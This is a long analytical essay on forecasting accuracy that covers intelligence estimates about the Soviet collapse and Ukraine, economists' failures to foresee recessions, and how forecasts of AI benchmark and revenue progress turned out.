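| November 1989 | The crisis would continue for two years, with the government staying broadly on course | 25 months |
| November 1990 | The country might come apart, and the Communist order was "in its death throes" | 13 months |
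| April 1991 | Hardliners might try to seize power, and were likely to fail in the long run | 8 months |

The 1989 US National Intelligence Estimate on the Soviet Union included a dissent from the CIA's head of analysis, who thought the estimate understated how much the country would change over the next two years. The dissent was more accurate than the main text.

The 1990 estimate on the Soviet Union gave odds for four scenarios over the next year. The most likely, at about even odds, was that conditions would worsen but stop short of anarchy. Anarchy, military intervention and an improvement were each given a chance of one in five or less. In August 1991 hardliners attempted a coup that failed within three days, and the republics then broke up the union largely by agreement. None of the four scenarios quite describes that sequence.

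The agencies anticipated the Soviet collapse by the loose test used in the British Academy's letter to the Queen about the financial crisis. They described the weaknesses that caused the collapse and warned of a coup four months before it happened, but they did not forecast when the Soviet Union would break up or that it would do so peacefully. Their critics focus on earlier years, when the CIA overstated the size of the Soviet economy. Even if the CIA had recognized in 1980 that the economy was failing, it would still have struggled to predict the year of the collapse.

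### Ukraine, 2022

US agencies foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn against it. In early December officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. On February 18 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and the attack came six days later.

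The agencies had unusually good evidence, including satellite images of the troops gathering and information about Russian plans. Their underlying estimates are still secret, so the public record consists of officials' statements and press reports.

The same agencies were wrong about how the war would go. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Ukraine held the city, and Russian forces withdrew from the area around it by early April. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told senators in March that he had doubted Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been "a bad assessment on my part". Six months before the invasion, the agencies had made the opposite error in Afghanistan, where they expected government forces to hold out much longer than they did. Both forecasts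 depended on soldiers' will to fight, which satellite images can't show.

According to France's top general, French military intelligence expected that conquering Ukraine would take an enormous toll and therefore thought Russia would choose another option. The analysts were right about the toll but failed to anticipate the 2022 invasion. U.S. analysts made a similar mistake in September 1962, when they expected Moscow to avoid a bad gamble.

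Ukraine's leaders received the American warnings but played them down in public. In late January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. Ukraine called up its reserves only in the last days before the attack. Zelensky had reason to hesitate, since Russian troops had gathered on the border the previous spring without invading. A correct warning can therefore lead to little preparation, especially when it follows an earlier alarm and acting on it is expensive.

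### Continuity and breaks

A 94% success rate and these case histories can both be accurate because they describe different sets of events. Case histories cover events that surprised somebody. They cannot be used to calculate a hit rate because they leave out the crises that analysts saw coming and the quiet years when analysts correctly expected nothing to happen. Boettiger and Hastings made the same objection to studying only systems that collapsed.

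Friedman and Zeckhauser use the Arab Spring as an example of how intelligence agencies are judged. Most people, including the region's own rulers, did not foresee how far the 2011 uprisings would spread. Congress nevertheless held hearings that treated the surprise as another intelligence failure, and the agencies had no record of their other forecasts about the region to offer in reply.

The scored archives have the opposite bias. Mandel and Barnes quote two forecasts, both predicting that little would change, and don't report how many of the 1,514 forecasts concerned a real break. That number can't be read from the overall statistics either. They imply that either 40% or 60% of the forecast events happened, but an "event" could be a president's failure to win an election, so a correct forecast of continuity might count as an event that occurred.

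The analysts could have missed many upheavals with little effect on their overall accuracy score. If they had given a 10% chance to 20 upheavals that then happened, those errors would have added only about 0.011 to the Brier score. They were on the wrong side of 50% in about 90 of the 1,514 forecasts, and all 90 or so could have been missed upheavals. The division covered the Middle East until December 2011, so the period includes the fall of the governments of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya.

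A rule that always predicts no change would be a useful benchmark for intelligence forecasts. It would do well on many political questions. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) warns that borders, the spread of nuclear weapons and similar matters change so rarely that questions about them can make skill too easy to demonstrate. In the growth forecasts discussed earlier, never predicting a recession was right slightly more often than professional economists were in the spring before the forecast year. Researchers could run the same test on the Canadian archive if they sorted its forecasts by whether they predicted change.

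The US market study comes closest to a test of this kind, and forecasters did much worse there. At the 60% threshold, they still caught more than half of the events that happened, and their main fault was raising too many alarms, so the study doesn't show that they miss most breaks. But its questions came from reports whose writers had already considered that the events might happen. In the Iranian case, analysts dismissed the possibility that the Shah would fall, so no one would have extracted a question about it from their reports.

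Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because the organizers write the questions. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes a tournament in which 743 participants forecast 199 events over two years. However, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that tournament results don't transfer directly to official estimates, because agencies' reports go through long reviews that may make them better or worse. Participants can also forecast only the events that organizers think to ask about.

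### Keeping score

Friedman and Zeckhauser want the US agencies to record their estimates and score them for accuracy. The agencies already check whether analysts use sources properly and explain their uncertainty, but an analyst can do both and still be inaccurate. Without scores, managers can't tell whether long reviews or new techniques improve accuracy, and an analyst who is usually right can lose credit because of one conspicuous miss.

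Sherman Kent thought that outsiders' question about how accurate the estimates were was almost impossible to answer. The main objections have reasonable replies:

- **A forecast of 70% can't be right or wrong.** One forecast can't, but many can. If events that analysts call 70% likely happen half the time, the analysts are overconfident.
- **Every case is unique.** Scoring measures the analysts' judgment across cases, and unique cases are where governments depend on that judgment most.
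- **Analysts don't use numbers.** US estimates already rank seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain". If the terms divide the scale evenly, "likely" means about 65%, which is close to the 69% that people usually take it to mean.
- **The subjects differ in difficulty.** The best possible Brier score is 0.25 for coin flips and about 0.07 for guessing whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace, so managers should compare only analysts who work on similar problems.
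- **It would cost too much.** A CIA official once estimated that the output of nearly 20 years contained at least 25,000 judgments. Five people scoring one each working day could keep up with that.

A government that hears a good warning may prevent the event, which makes the forecast look like a false alarm. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of this in their ten documents, but those were mostly commercial reports, which governments had less reason to act on. They suggest having independent reviewers rate whether each forecast influenced events, then comparing the forecasts that did with those that didn't. That would help with routine cases, but rarely with the few major warnings that prompted a large response.

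Early warnings can be well calibrated even when most of the events they warn about never happen. An agency that gives a 10% chance to each of 50 possible coups is well calibrated if five of them happen. Governments often need warnings when the odds are about that low, because by the time a coup is probable it may be too late to prepare. Analysts who fear that readers will ignore low odds have a reason to exaggerate them, which gives readers a reason to discount the warnings. A published record of the odds would weaken both incentives.

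Friedman and Zeckhauser's most useful proposal for studying surprises is a database of every scenario that analysts considered, with dates. After an unexpected event, reviewers could check whether anyone had considered it, how long before, and how likely they had thought it was. This would separate failing to think of an event from underestimating its likelihood, which case histories often mix together. In 1962, analysts considered the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba but judged it unlikely. An agency that never thought of the event needs a different remedy, such as asking outsiders what it has left out. Over many years, the database would also show how many events with similar odds never happened.

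The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is usually ambiguous and each remedy has drawbacks. Analysts who are told to warn earlier raise more false alarms, and officials then learn to ignore them. When someone is appointed to argue against the consensus, the dissent soon becomes a ritual that nobody listens to. Betts also held that the leaders who receive intelligence usually make the most serious errors, because they see what they expect to see and often have reasons not to act.

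The four cases support much of Betts's argument. Better analysis alone would not have made Zelensky mobilize in January or persuaded the White House to prepare for the Shah's fall, and no technique would have reliably revealed Khrushchev's plans before there were photographs. But Betts's argument doesn't justify leaving estimates unscored. He thought modest improvements were possible, and Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such improvements are worthwhile but too small to notice without measurement. An agency that scored its estimates could also learn which surprises were unavoidable and which came from assumptions its analysts had failed to test.

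## Why forecasters miss turning points

A forecaster can miss a recession without making a mistake. A growth forecast is a single number, so a forecaster who rightly thinks a recession is unlikely will publish a positive number, even if a recession follows.

### A positive forecast can hide a real worry

Suppose growth next year will be 3% if the expansion continues and −2% if a recession comes. If p is the chance of a recession, the average outcome is

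forecast = 3 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 3 − 5p

Suppose the economy grows 3% in a year without a recession and shrinks 2% in a year with one. If the probability of recession is p, average expected growth is below zero only if p is above 60%. A forecaster who sees a 25% chance of recession, about twice the usual rate, and publishes the average will forecast growth of 1.75%. If the 25% is right, a recession follows one in four such forecasts, and each of those counts as a miss. A forecaster who publishes the most likely outcome instead of the average predicts a recession only when p is above 50%, and so would miss the same recessions.

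Forecasters who report expected growth will predict a recession only when its probability exceeds a threshold, which is normal growth divided by the gap between normal growth and growth in a recession. If a recession would shrink the economy by 2%, the threshold is 75% in a country that usually grows by 6% and 33% in one that usually grows by 1%. Equally skilled forecasters will therefore predict fewer recessions in fast-growing countries.

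In a recession year, the 1.75% forecast is 3.75 points too high. In the other three years out of four it is 1.25 points too low, so the errors average to zero over many years. Averaging errors over recession years alone makes even an unbiased forecaster look too optimistic.

Averaging over possible outcomes does not fully excuse the missed recessions, though. In the 153 recession years that An and colleagues studied, the average private growth forecast was about 3% in April of the year before and 2% that October, but output fell by almost 3%. If 3% growth and a 3% fall were the only possible outcomes, the October forecast would imply a recession chance of about 17%. Forecasters with good information would often have put the chance above 50% or 60% by then, but the actual forecasts implied this in only 14 of the 153 cases.

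Forecasters had so little to go on partly because an expansion's age does not seem to help predict when it will end. In the San Francisco Fed letter described earlier, Loungani and Trehan cite research by Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch on the postwar United States, which found that recessions became more likely to end the longer they lasted, but expansions did not. That helps explain why forecasters predict recoveries so much better than recessions.

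### Revising too slowly

Forecasters may also have the information but respond to it too slowly. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed testing for this by checking whether successive revisions to a forecast are uncorrelated, as they should be in a good forecast. If a forecaster cuts a growth forecast in April and another cut in October is already predictable, the forecaster should have made both cuts in April. The test uses only the forecasts, so later changes to the GDP data do not affect it.

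Nordhaus ran 51 tests on revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them, when chance alone would give about half. He blamed habit, writing that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". Nordhaus and Durlauf had already found in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984) that major forecasters were rational in many respects but absorbed shocks slowly, as if they disliked large, sudden changes.

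An and colleagues applied the test to growth forecasts for 63 countries:

revision from April to October = a + b × revision from the previous October to April

After cutting a forecast by one point by April, private forecasters typically cut it by another 0.35 points by October, and the IMF by another 0.21. Both groups revised more slowly for emerging economies than for advanced ones.

An and colleagues then let b differ in recession years. It dropped from 0.35 to 0.09 for private forecasters and from 0.13 to 0.02 for the IMF. Neither recession figure was statistically different from zero, and they concluded that slow revision disappears in recessions.

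That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The equation has a separate term for recession years, and its estimate implies that forecasters cut their growth forecasts by about 1.6 points more between April and October of those years, regardless of their earlier revisions. Forecasters were still making large downward revisions, which the equation attributes to the recession, even though they could not be sure in April that one was happening. The test also starts in October of the previous year, so it can't detect slow revision before then.

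### How much news forecasters absorb

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, measured how much news forecasters miss. They compared the error in a panel's average forecast with the panel's latest revision:

outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

The coefficient β is zero when the panel's forecast reflects all the news, positive when the panel revises its forecast too little, and negative when it revises too much. For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, β was 1.23, so when the panel raised its forecast by one point, inflation typically turned out another 1.23 points above the new forecast.

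An example shows how such a number could arise. Everyone expects 3% inflation, and then news arrives that makes 1% the right forecast. If only 45% of forecasters take in the news this quarter, the average falls to 2.1%. The revision is −0.9 points and the remaining error is −1.1, a ratio of about 1.2. In general,

β = λ / (1 − λ)

where λ is the share of forecasters who have not updated. The estimate of 1.23 gives λ = 0.55, which means that a typical forecaster updates every six to seven months.

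Professional forecasters plainly look at the data more often than that. They may instead all update but treat each new figure as partly noise, and so give it less than half the weight it deserves. Coibion and Gorodnichenko preferred this explanation because β differed from one economic variable to another, which should not happen if forecasters updated everything at once every few months. In forecasts of growth and four other variables for 12 industrialized countries, β was positive in every country, ranging from 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain.

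The delay shrank during the volatile 1970s and early 1980s, then grew as the economy became calmer. It also shrank substantially in US recessions, but only after a few quarters. Forecasters may therefore be slowest at the end of a long calm, when a turning point would surprise them most. They showed no important delay after the September 11, 2001 attacks, a shock nobody could overlook.

Forecasters revise too slowly, but this seems to explain little of their worst failure, in 2007–2009. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by Christopher Crowe that correcting consensus forecasts for slow revision would have reduced their mean squared error by only about 5% in that period. The correction extends the latest revision, so it adds nothing until forecasters have begun to cut their forecasts.

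### Overreaction to good news

In the newest large study, *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025) found what looks like the opposite result. They ran a similar regression on IMF forecasts for up to 188 countries and 13 variables, published between 1990 and early 2024. β was negative, at −0.32 for forecasts of the next year and −0.27 for forecasts three years ahead, which means that the IMF had, on average, revised its forecasts too much.

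They then separated good news from bad. For example, upward revisions to growth and downward revisions to unemployment count as good news. The table shows β for each, first for all revisions and then without the roughly 2% that were larger than 10 points.

| Years ahead | Good news, all | Bad news, all | Good news, without the largest | Bad news, without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
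| 2 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.01 |

When good news led the IMF to raise a forecast by one point, the outcome typically fell more than 0.4 points short of the new figure. Except in its largest revisions, the IMF responded to bad news by about the right amount, though it reacted too little to bad news when forecasting unemployment three years ahead.

Aktuğ and Rezghi explain this by where forecasters direct their attention. In their model, forecasters lean on the most recent figures because those come to mind easily. Checking the long-run average takes more effort, so they do it only when a mistake would be serious, and mistakes are more serious in bad times. Consistent with this, the IMF's overreaction in its next-year forecasts was weaker when output was shrinking (−0.22) than when it was growing (−0.36). The IMF also overreacted less to good news about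 countries with IMF programs, although that difference was statistically clear only at longer horizons.

If the pattern holds before recessions, a run of good figures late in an expansion pushes forecasts too high when the risk of recession is rising. This would also help explain why Celasun and colleagues found that IMF growth forecasts for two to five years ahead were too optimistic.

### How both results can be right

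An average of many forecasts can move too slowly even if every forecaster who revises overreacts. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern among professional forecasters. Suppose ten people expect 3% growth and news arrives that justifies 1%. Four notice it and overreact, cutting their forecasts to 0.5%, while the other six stay at 3%. The average falls to 2%, only half the cut the news justified. Aktuğ and Rezghi treat IMF forecasts as individual forecasts rather than averages, because a small team of economists produces each country's numbers.

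That can't be the whole explanation, because Aktuğ and Rezghi also found overreaction in Consensus Economics forecasts. They also looked up to three years ahead, while An and colleagues tested revisions made within about a year of the outcome. At the longer horizon, good news about this year may tempt forecasters to raise their forecasts for every later year too.

The studies also treat worldwide shocks differently. Aktuğ and Rezghi's regression removes errors that are common to all countries in a given year. That is a sensible way to isolate national news, but it also removes much of the error from 2009, when forecasters were too optimistic about most of the world at once. Their finding that the IMF responds well to bad news is therefore weak evidence of how it handles global recessions.

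Evidence on the IMF's growth forecasts is also mixed. Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between successive revisions at a given horizon, but An and colleagues found a modest one. The evidence that forecasters revise slowly is stronger for averages of private forecasts than for the IMF.

### When the average itself changes

Forecasters can revise too slowly or too much only if a right answer was available. Models fitted to past data face another problem when the economy changes. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) call location shifts, which are changes in the average level around which a series moves, "the key culprit" in forecast failure. A lasting location shift is a form of regime shift.

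Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. In simplified form, their series follows the rule

next value = μ + ρ × current value + random shock

If each value of a series equals μ plus ρ times the previous value, plus a random shock with mean zero, the series has a long-run average of μ / (1 − ρ). With μ = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the average is 50. If ρ falls to 0.4, the average falls to about 17, but a forecaster who does not know that ρ has changed keeps using 0.8 and expecting a return toward 50.

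The table shows this case without the random shocks. The change comes in period 1, and the old rule returns in period 6. The last column shows a "robust" forecast, which ignores the long-run average and adds 0.8 times the latest change to the latest value.

| Period | Outcome | Forecast from the old model | Robust forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 15.6 |
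| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 16.6 |

From period 2 to period 5, the old model predicts a rebound every time, but the series keeps falling. OECD forecasters made the same kind of error during the euro crisis, which they repeatedly expected to ease.

Hendry and Mizon also raised μ to 50, halved ρ and left a relevant variable out of the model, all at once, but chose the numbers so that the long-run average stayed the same. The forecasts were fine, but a model with the correct variables, and even their correct future values, failed badly when the average moved. Forecasters can therefore fail despite understanding the economy well, or do well despite understanding it poorly. Many different combinations of changes also produce nearly identical data, so nobody can tell which relationship broke until long afterwards.

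Robust forecasts are the main remedy. Hendry and Mizon found that, for UK output from early 2008, a robust forecast had roughly half the typical error of a standard model over the first five quarters. But robust forecasts are less accurate in normal times. In the years before the crisis, the typical error was 2.1 points for the robust forecast and 1.3 for the standard model.

Other remedies have limits too. Adding a variable that explains past breaks helps only if forecasters can predict that variable's next break. Averaging forecasts from several models, which Clements and Hendry discuss, often works, although the reasons aren't always clear. Early figures for parts of the economy can reveal a break sooner, but statisticians may revise them heavily.

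None of these methods predicts the break itself. In the table, the robust forecast is just as wrong as the old model in period 1, and it misses the recovery in period 6, which the old model gets right. Robust methods therefore suit regime shifts, where the old average doesn't return. For a short recession, the usual assumption of a return to normal may work better. In the first quarters of a downturn, forecasters don't know whether they face a regime shift or a short recession.

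### Reputation and the herd

Forecasters may also see trouble and choose not to publish it. The Wall Street forecaster Gary Shilling told Euromoney magazine that "Most economists are paid to be cheerleaders." If a false alarm costs a forecaster more than a miss, the sensible threshold for predicting a recession rises:

predict a recession only if p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

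If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful to a forecaster, the forecaster should predict a turning point only when its probability exceeds 50%. If a false alarm is three times as harmful, the threshold is 75%. A miss can do little harm when everyone else misses too, because clients have no more accurate rival to turn to. A forecaster with little reputation to lose may instead have an incentive to predict a turning point, since being the only one to get it right can make a career.

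The San Francisco Fed letter describes some direct evidence of herding. Giampiero Gallo, Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon found in three countries that the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasts. The average can then settle on a figure far from the outcome. Following the consensus could be reasonable, because averages usually beat individual forecasts, but forecasters who copy the average stop contributing their own information to it.

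A concern for reputation could also produce the slow revisions described earlier. Coibion and Gorodnichenko imagine a forecaster who knows the right answer but dislikes changing the story told to clients. Such a forecaster minimizes

(outcome − forecast)² + α × (forecast − previous forecast)²

The resulting forecast is a weighted average of the right answer and the old forecast, and the regression of errors on revisions gives β = α. The regression alone therefore can't show whether a β of 1.23 means that forecasters lack information or that they care about consistency.

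Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied households, who answer surveys anonymously, and investors, who lose money if they cling to an old view. Both groups have less reputation at stake than professional forecasters, but their inflation expectations also moved too slowly. β was about 1.3 for professionals, smaller but clearly positive for households, and higher but less precisely estimated for financial markets. This is good evidence that slow revision doesn't require reputational concerns.

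Coibion and Gorodnichenko's finding that academic economists revised faster than commercial bank economists is less convincing evidence against the reputation explanation. They assumed that academics care more about appearances because they write for outsiders. But bank economists also have clients and bosses to please, as Shilling's complaint suggests, so the result could equally support the explanation. All of these tests concern inflation, and a wrong inflation forecast probably embarrasses a forecaster less than predicting a recession that never comes.

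Official bodies have an additional reason to avoid forecasting a crisis or recession. A central bank that warns of a banking crisis may frighten depositors into causing one, and an IMF economist who forecasts a recession must defend the forecast to that country's government. The groupthink that evaluators found at the IMF came partly from such worries.

Comparing officials' confidential forecasts with their public ones gives a rough test of whether they regularly see crises coming and hide them to avoid alarming the public. Before 2008, the confidential forecasts at the Federal Reserve and the IMF were not much gloomier than the public ones. American analysts were just as wrong about Iran in classified reports. Fear of alarming the public therefore can't explain these misses, although fear of contradicting a boss or colleague still could.

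### Warnings that prevent the event

A correct recession warning can look like a false alarm if governments act on it and prevent the recession. Suppose an agency gives 20 warnings over many years. If governments did nothing, 12 would come true, and another 6 recessions would come without warning. If governments instead responded to the warnings and prevented half of the 12, only 6 warnings would come true, and the share of recessions the agency predicted would fall from two-thirds to half.

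| | No response | Response prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by a recession | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms | 8 | 14 |
| Recessions without a warning | 6 | 6 |
| Hit rate | 67% | 50% |
| Share of warnings that came true | 60% | 30% |

The agency's judgment is the same in both columns. Its record looks much worse in the second, even though it did more good there, because the recessions that remain are disproportionately ones nobody foresaw.

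If governments prevented the recessions that forecasters predicted, that could in principle explain the poor record of growth forecasts, but it would also produce many false alarms, and forecasters raised very few. In April of the year before, private forecasters predicted 5 of 153 recessions and gave 8 false alarms. Even if governments had prevented a recession in all 8 of those cases, forecasters would have foreseen only 13 out of 161, or 8%. Under the same generous assumption, the IMF would have foreseen 20 out of 167, or 12%.

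Forecasts are harder to judge when a forecaster sees a recession coming but publishes positive growth because they expect the central bank to prevent it. The record then contains no false alarm. If forecasters state the policy they assume, researchers can partly address this by rerunning the forecast with the policy that followed, as ECB staff did with actual energy prices. Expected rate cuts can't explain why Federal Reserve staff missed the recession in January 2008, because their forecast assumed no cuts.

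Forecasts can also help cause the turning points they are meant to predict. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of optimism from other causes. They found that recessions, budget trouble and difficulty paying for imports and foreign debts were more likely in countries where the IMF's earlier growth forecasts had been too optimistic. One plausible explanation is that governments and companies borrow in expectation of growth that never arrives. If so, an optimistic forecaster may help cause the recession they later miss. An alarming forecast could likewise cause a bank run and then be counted as correct.

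### Separating lack of information from lack of incentive

An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may miss turning points because of limited information, incentives or habit, without choosing among these explanations. Their best clue is that forecasters miss booms as well as recessions. They interpret this both as a sign that forecasters lack information and as support for Nordhaus's idea that people are reluctant to absorb news of any kind, but they can't tell from their comparison which is right.

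Some other comparisons can help, although each covers only part of the problem.

| Comparison | If forecasters lack information | If they hold back what they know | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and public forecasts | Similar | Secret forecasts are gloomier | Similar before 2008 |
| Booms and recessions | Miss both | Miss mainly recessions | Missed both |
| Professionals and anonymous households | Both revise slowly | Professionals revise slowly, households don't | Both revised inflation forecasts slowly |
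| Professionals and a simple model using public data | Model is no better | Model can be better | Yield curve was better a year ahead, then gave a false alarm in 2022–23 |

The first three comparisons support the explanation that forecasters miss turning points because they lack information. The yield curve is the main evidence against that explanation. Incentives could explain why forecasters gave the curve too little weight, but so could neglect or reasonable doubt about it.

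Asking forecasters for probabilities also helps show whether they are withholding what they know. In February 2008 the US professional panel forecast growth but put the odds of a fall in output at nearly even. The probabilities showed a concern that a single growth number could not express. The panel's probabilities for a year ahead were almost constant, which suggests its members had little knowledge to withhold that far ahead.

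A cleaner test would randomly assign half of a forecasting panel to publish recession probabilities under their own names, and pay the other half by Brier score for forecasts that stay secret. If the secret group gave higher probabilities before recessions and similar ones in quiet years, incentives would be the problem. If both groups missed the same recessions, better incentives would not help. The experiment would need many countries, since recessions occur in only about 12% of years and often strike many countries at once.

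## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress predict a test score on a fixed date, so researchers can check them more easily than most political forecasts. AI capabilities have kept rising, and forecasters have mostly misjudged how fast, whereas economists fail when a rising series turns down.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular threats to humanity or superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

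| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these count as four yes-or-no events, the Brier scores are about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Forecasting 50% for each would have scored 0.25. But the four results came from one wave of progress, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

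The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI did not extend to other subjects. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate.

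Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or series that move slowly. Participants' accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to how likely they thought a later catastrophe was.

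### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest collected forecasts of AI in 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

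| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
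| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were easier to make than they look. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% soon after the survey opened, so many respondents did not have to predict that jump. The worst miss was on Cybench, where some respondents ignored the existing trend and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

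Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted one year of benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later, so the scores were little help in judging which group's long-run view was better.

The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting point, since the three companies' annualized revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion starting from $6.4 billion. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If OpenAI's $5.5 billion had tripled and Anthropic's $0.9 billion had grown tenfold, the total would have been about $25.5 billion. Most of the surprise came from applying one growth rate to the companies' combined revenue, even though the fastest-growing part was becoming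 a larger share of it.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a truly new biological threat. They also wrongly expected that models wouldn't give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat, which was the other way to reach a "high" rating. Because OpenAI sets the ratings, respondents had to predict the company's judgment as well as the models' abilities.

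### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy groups, who answer questions alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader commented that the subset had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The experts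 did underestimate the score, but ability improved less than the scores suggest.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

The median expert's 60% forecast was on the right side of 50% and adds only 0.16 to the sum of squared errors. The date was surprising, because a constant yearly chance that adds up to 60% by 2040 is about 6%, which implies less than a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

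Critics objected to a different question, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each description at that time. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute first reported these predicted vote shares as the probabilities of slow and rapid progress, and later corrected its wording. The two differ because a predicted share doesn't show how certain the panelist is. A panelist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one for whom 30% is only a best guess.

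The other objection was that even the slowest description assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected less had no option to choose, although the institute replied that they only had to pick the closest match. Events have weakened this objection for software and mathematics. In the slow description, humans still made almost all scientific breakthroughs in 2030, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026. The objection may still be fair for physical work, since the slow description also included household robots that make coffee.

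Famous individuals have tended to err in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of the 11 predictions it was following by September 2026. Only one of the five had come true, the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate AI companies' leaders usually are.

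### Forecasting the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter. For GPT-5 the figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

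Extrapolating the trend takes one line:

time horizon after t months = time horizon now × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. Small differences in d soon matter.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times |

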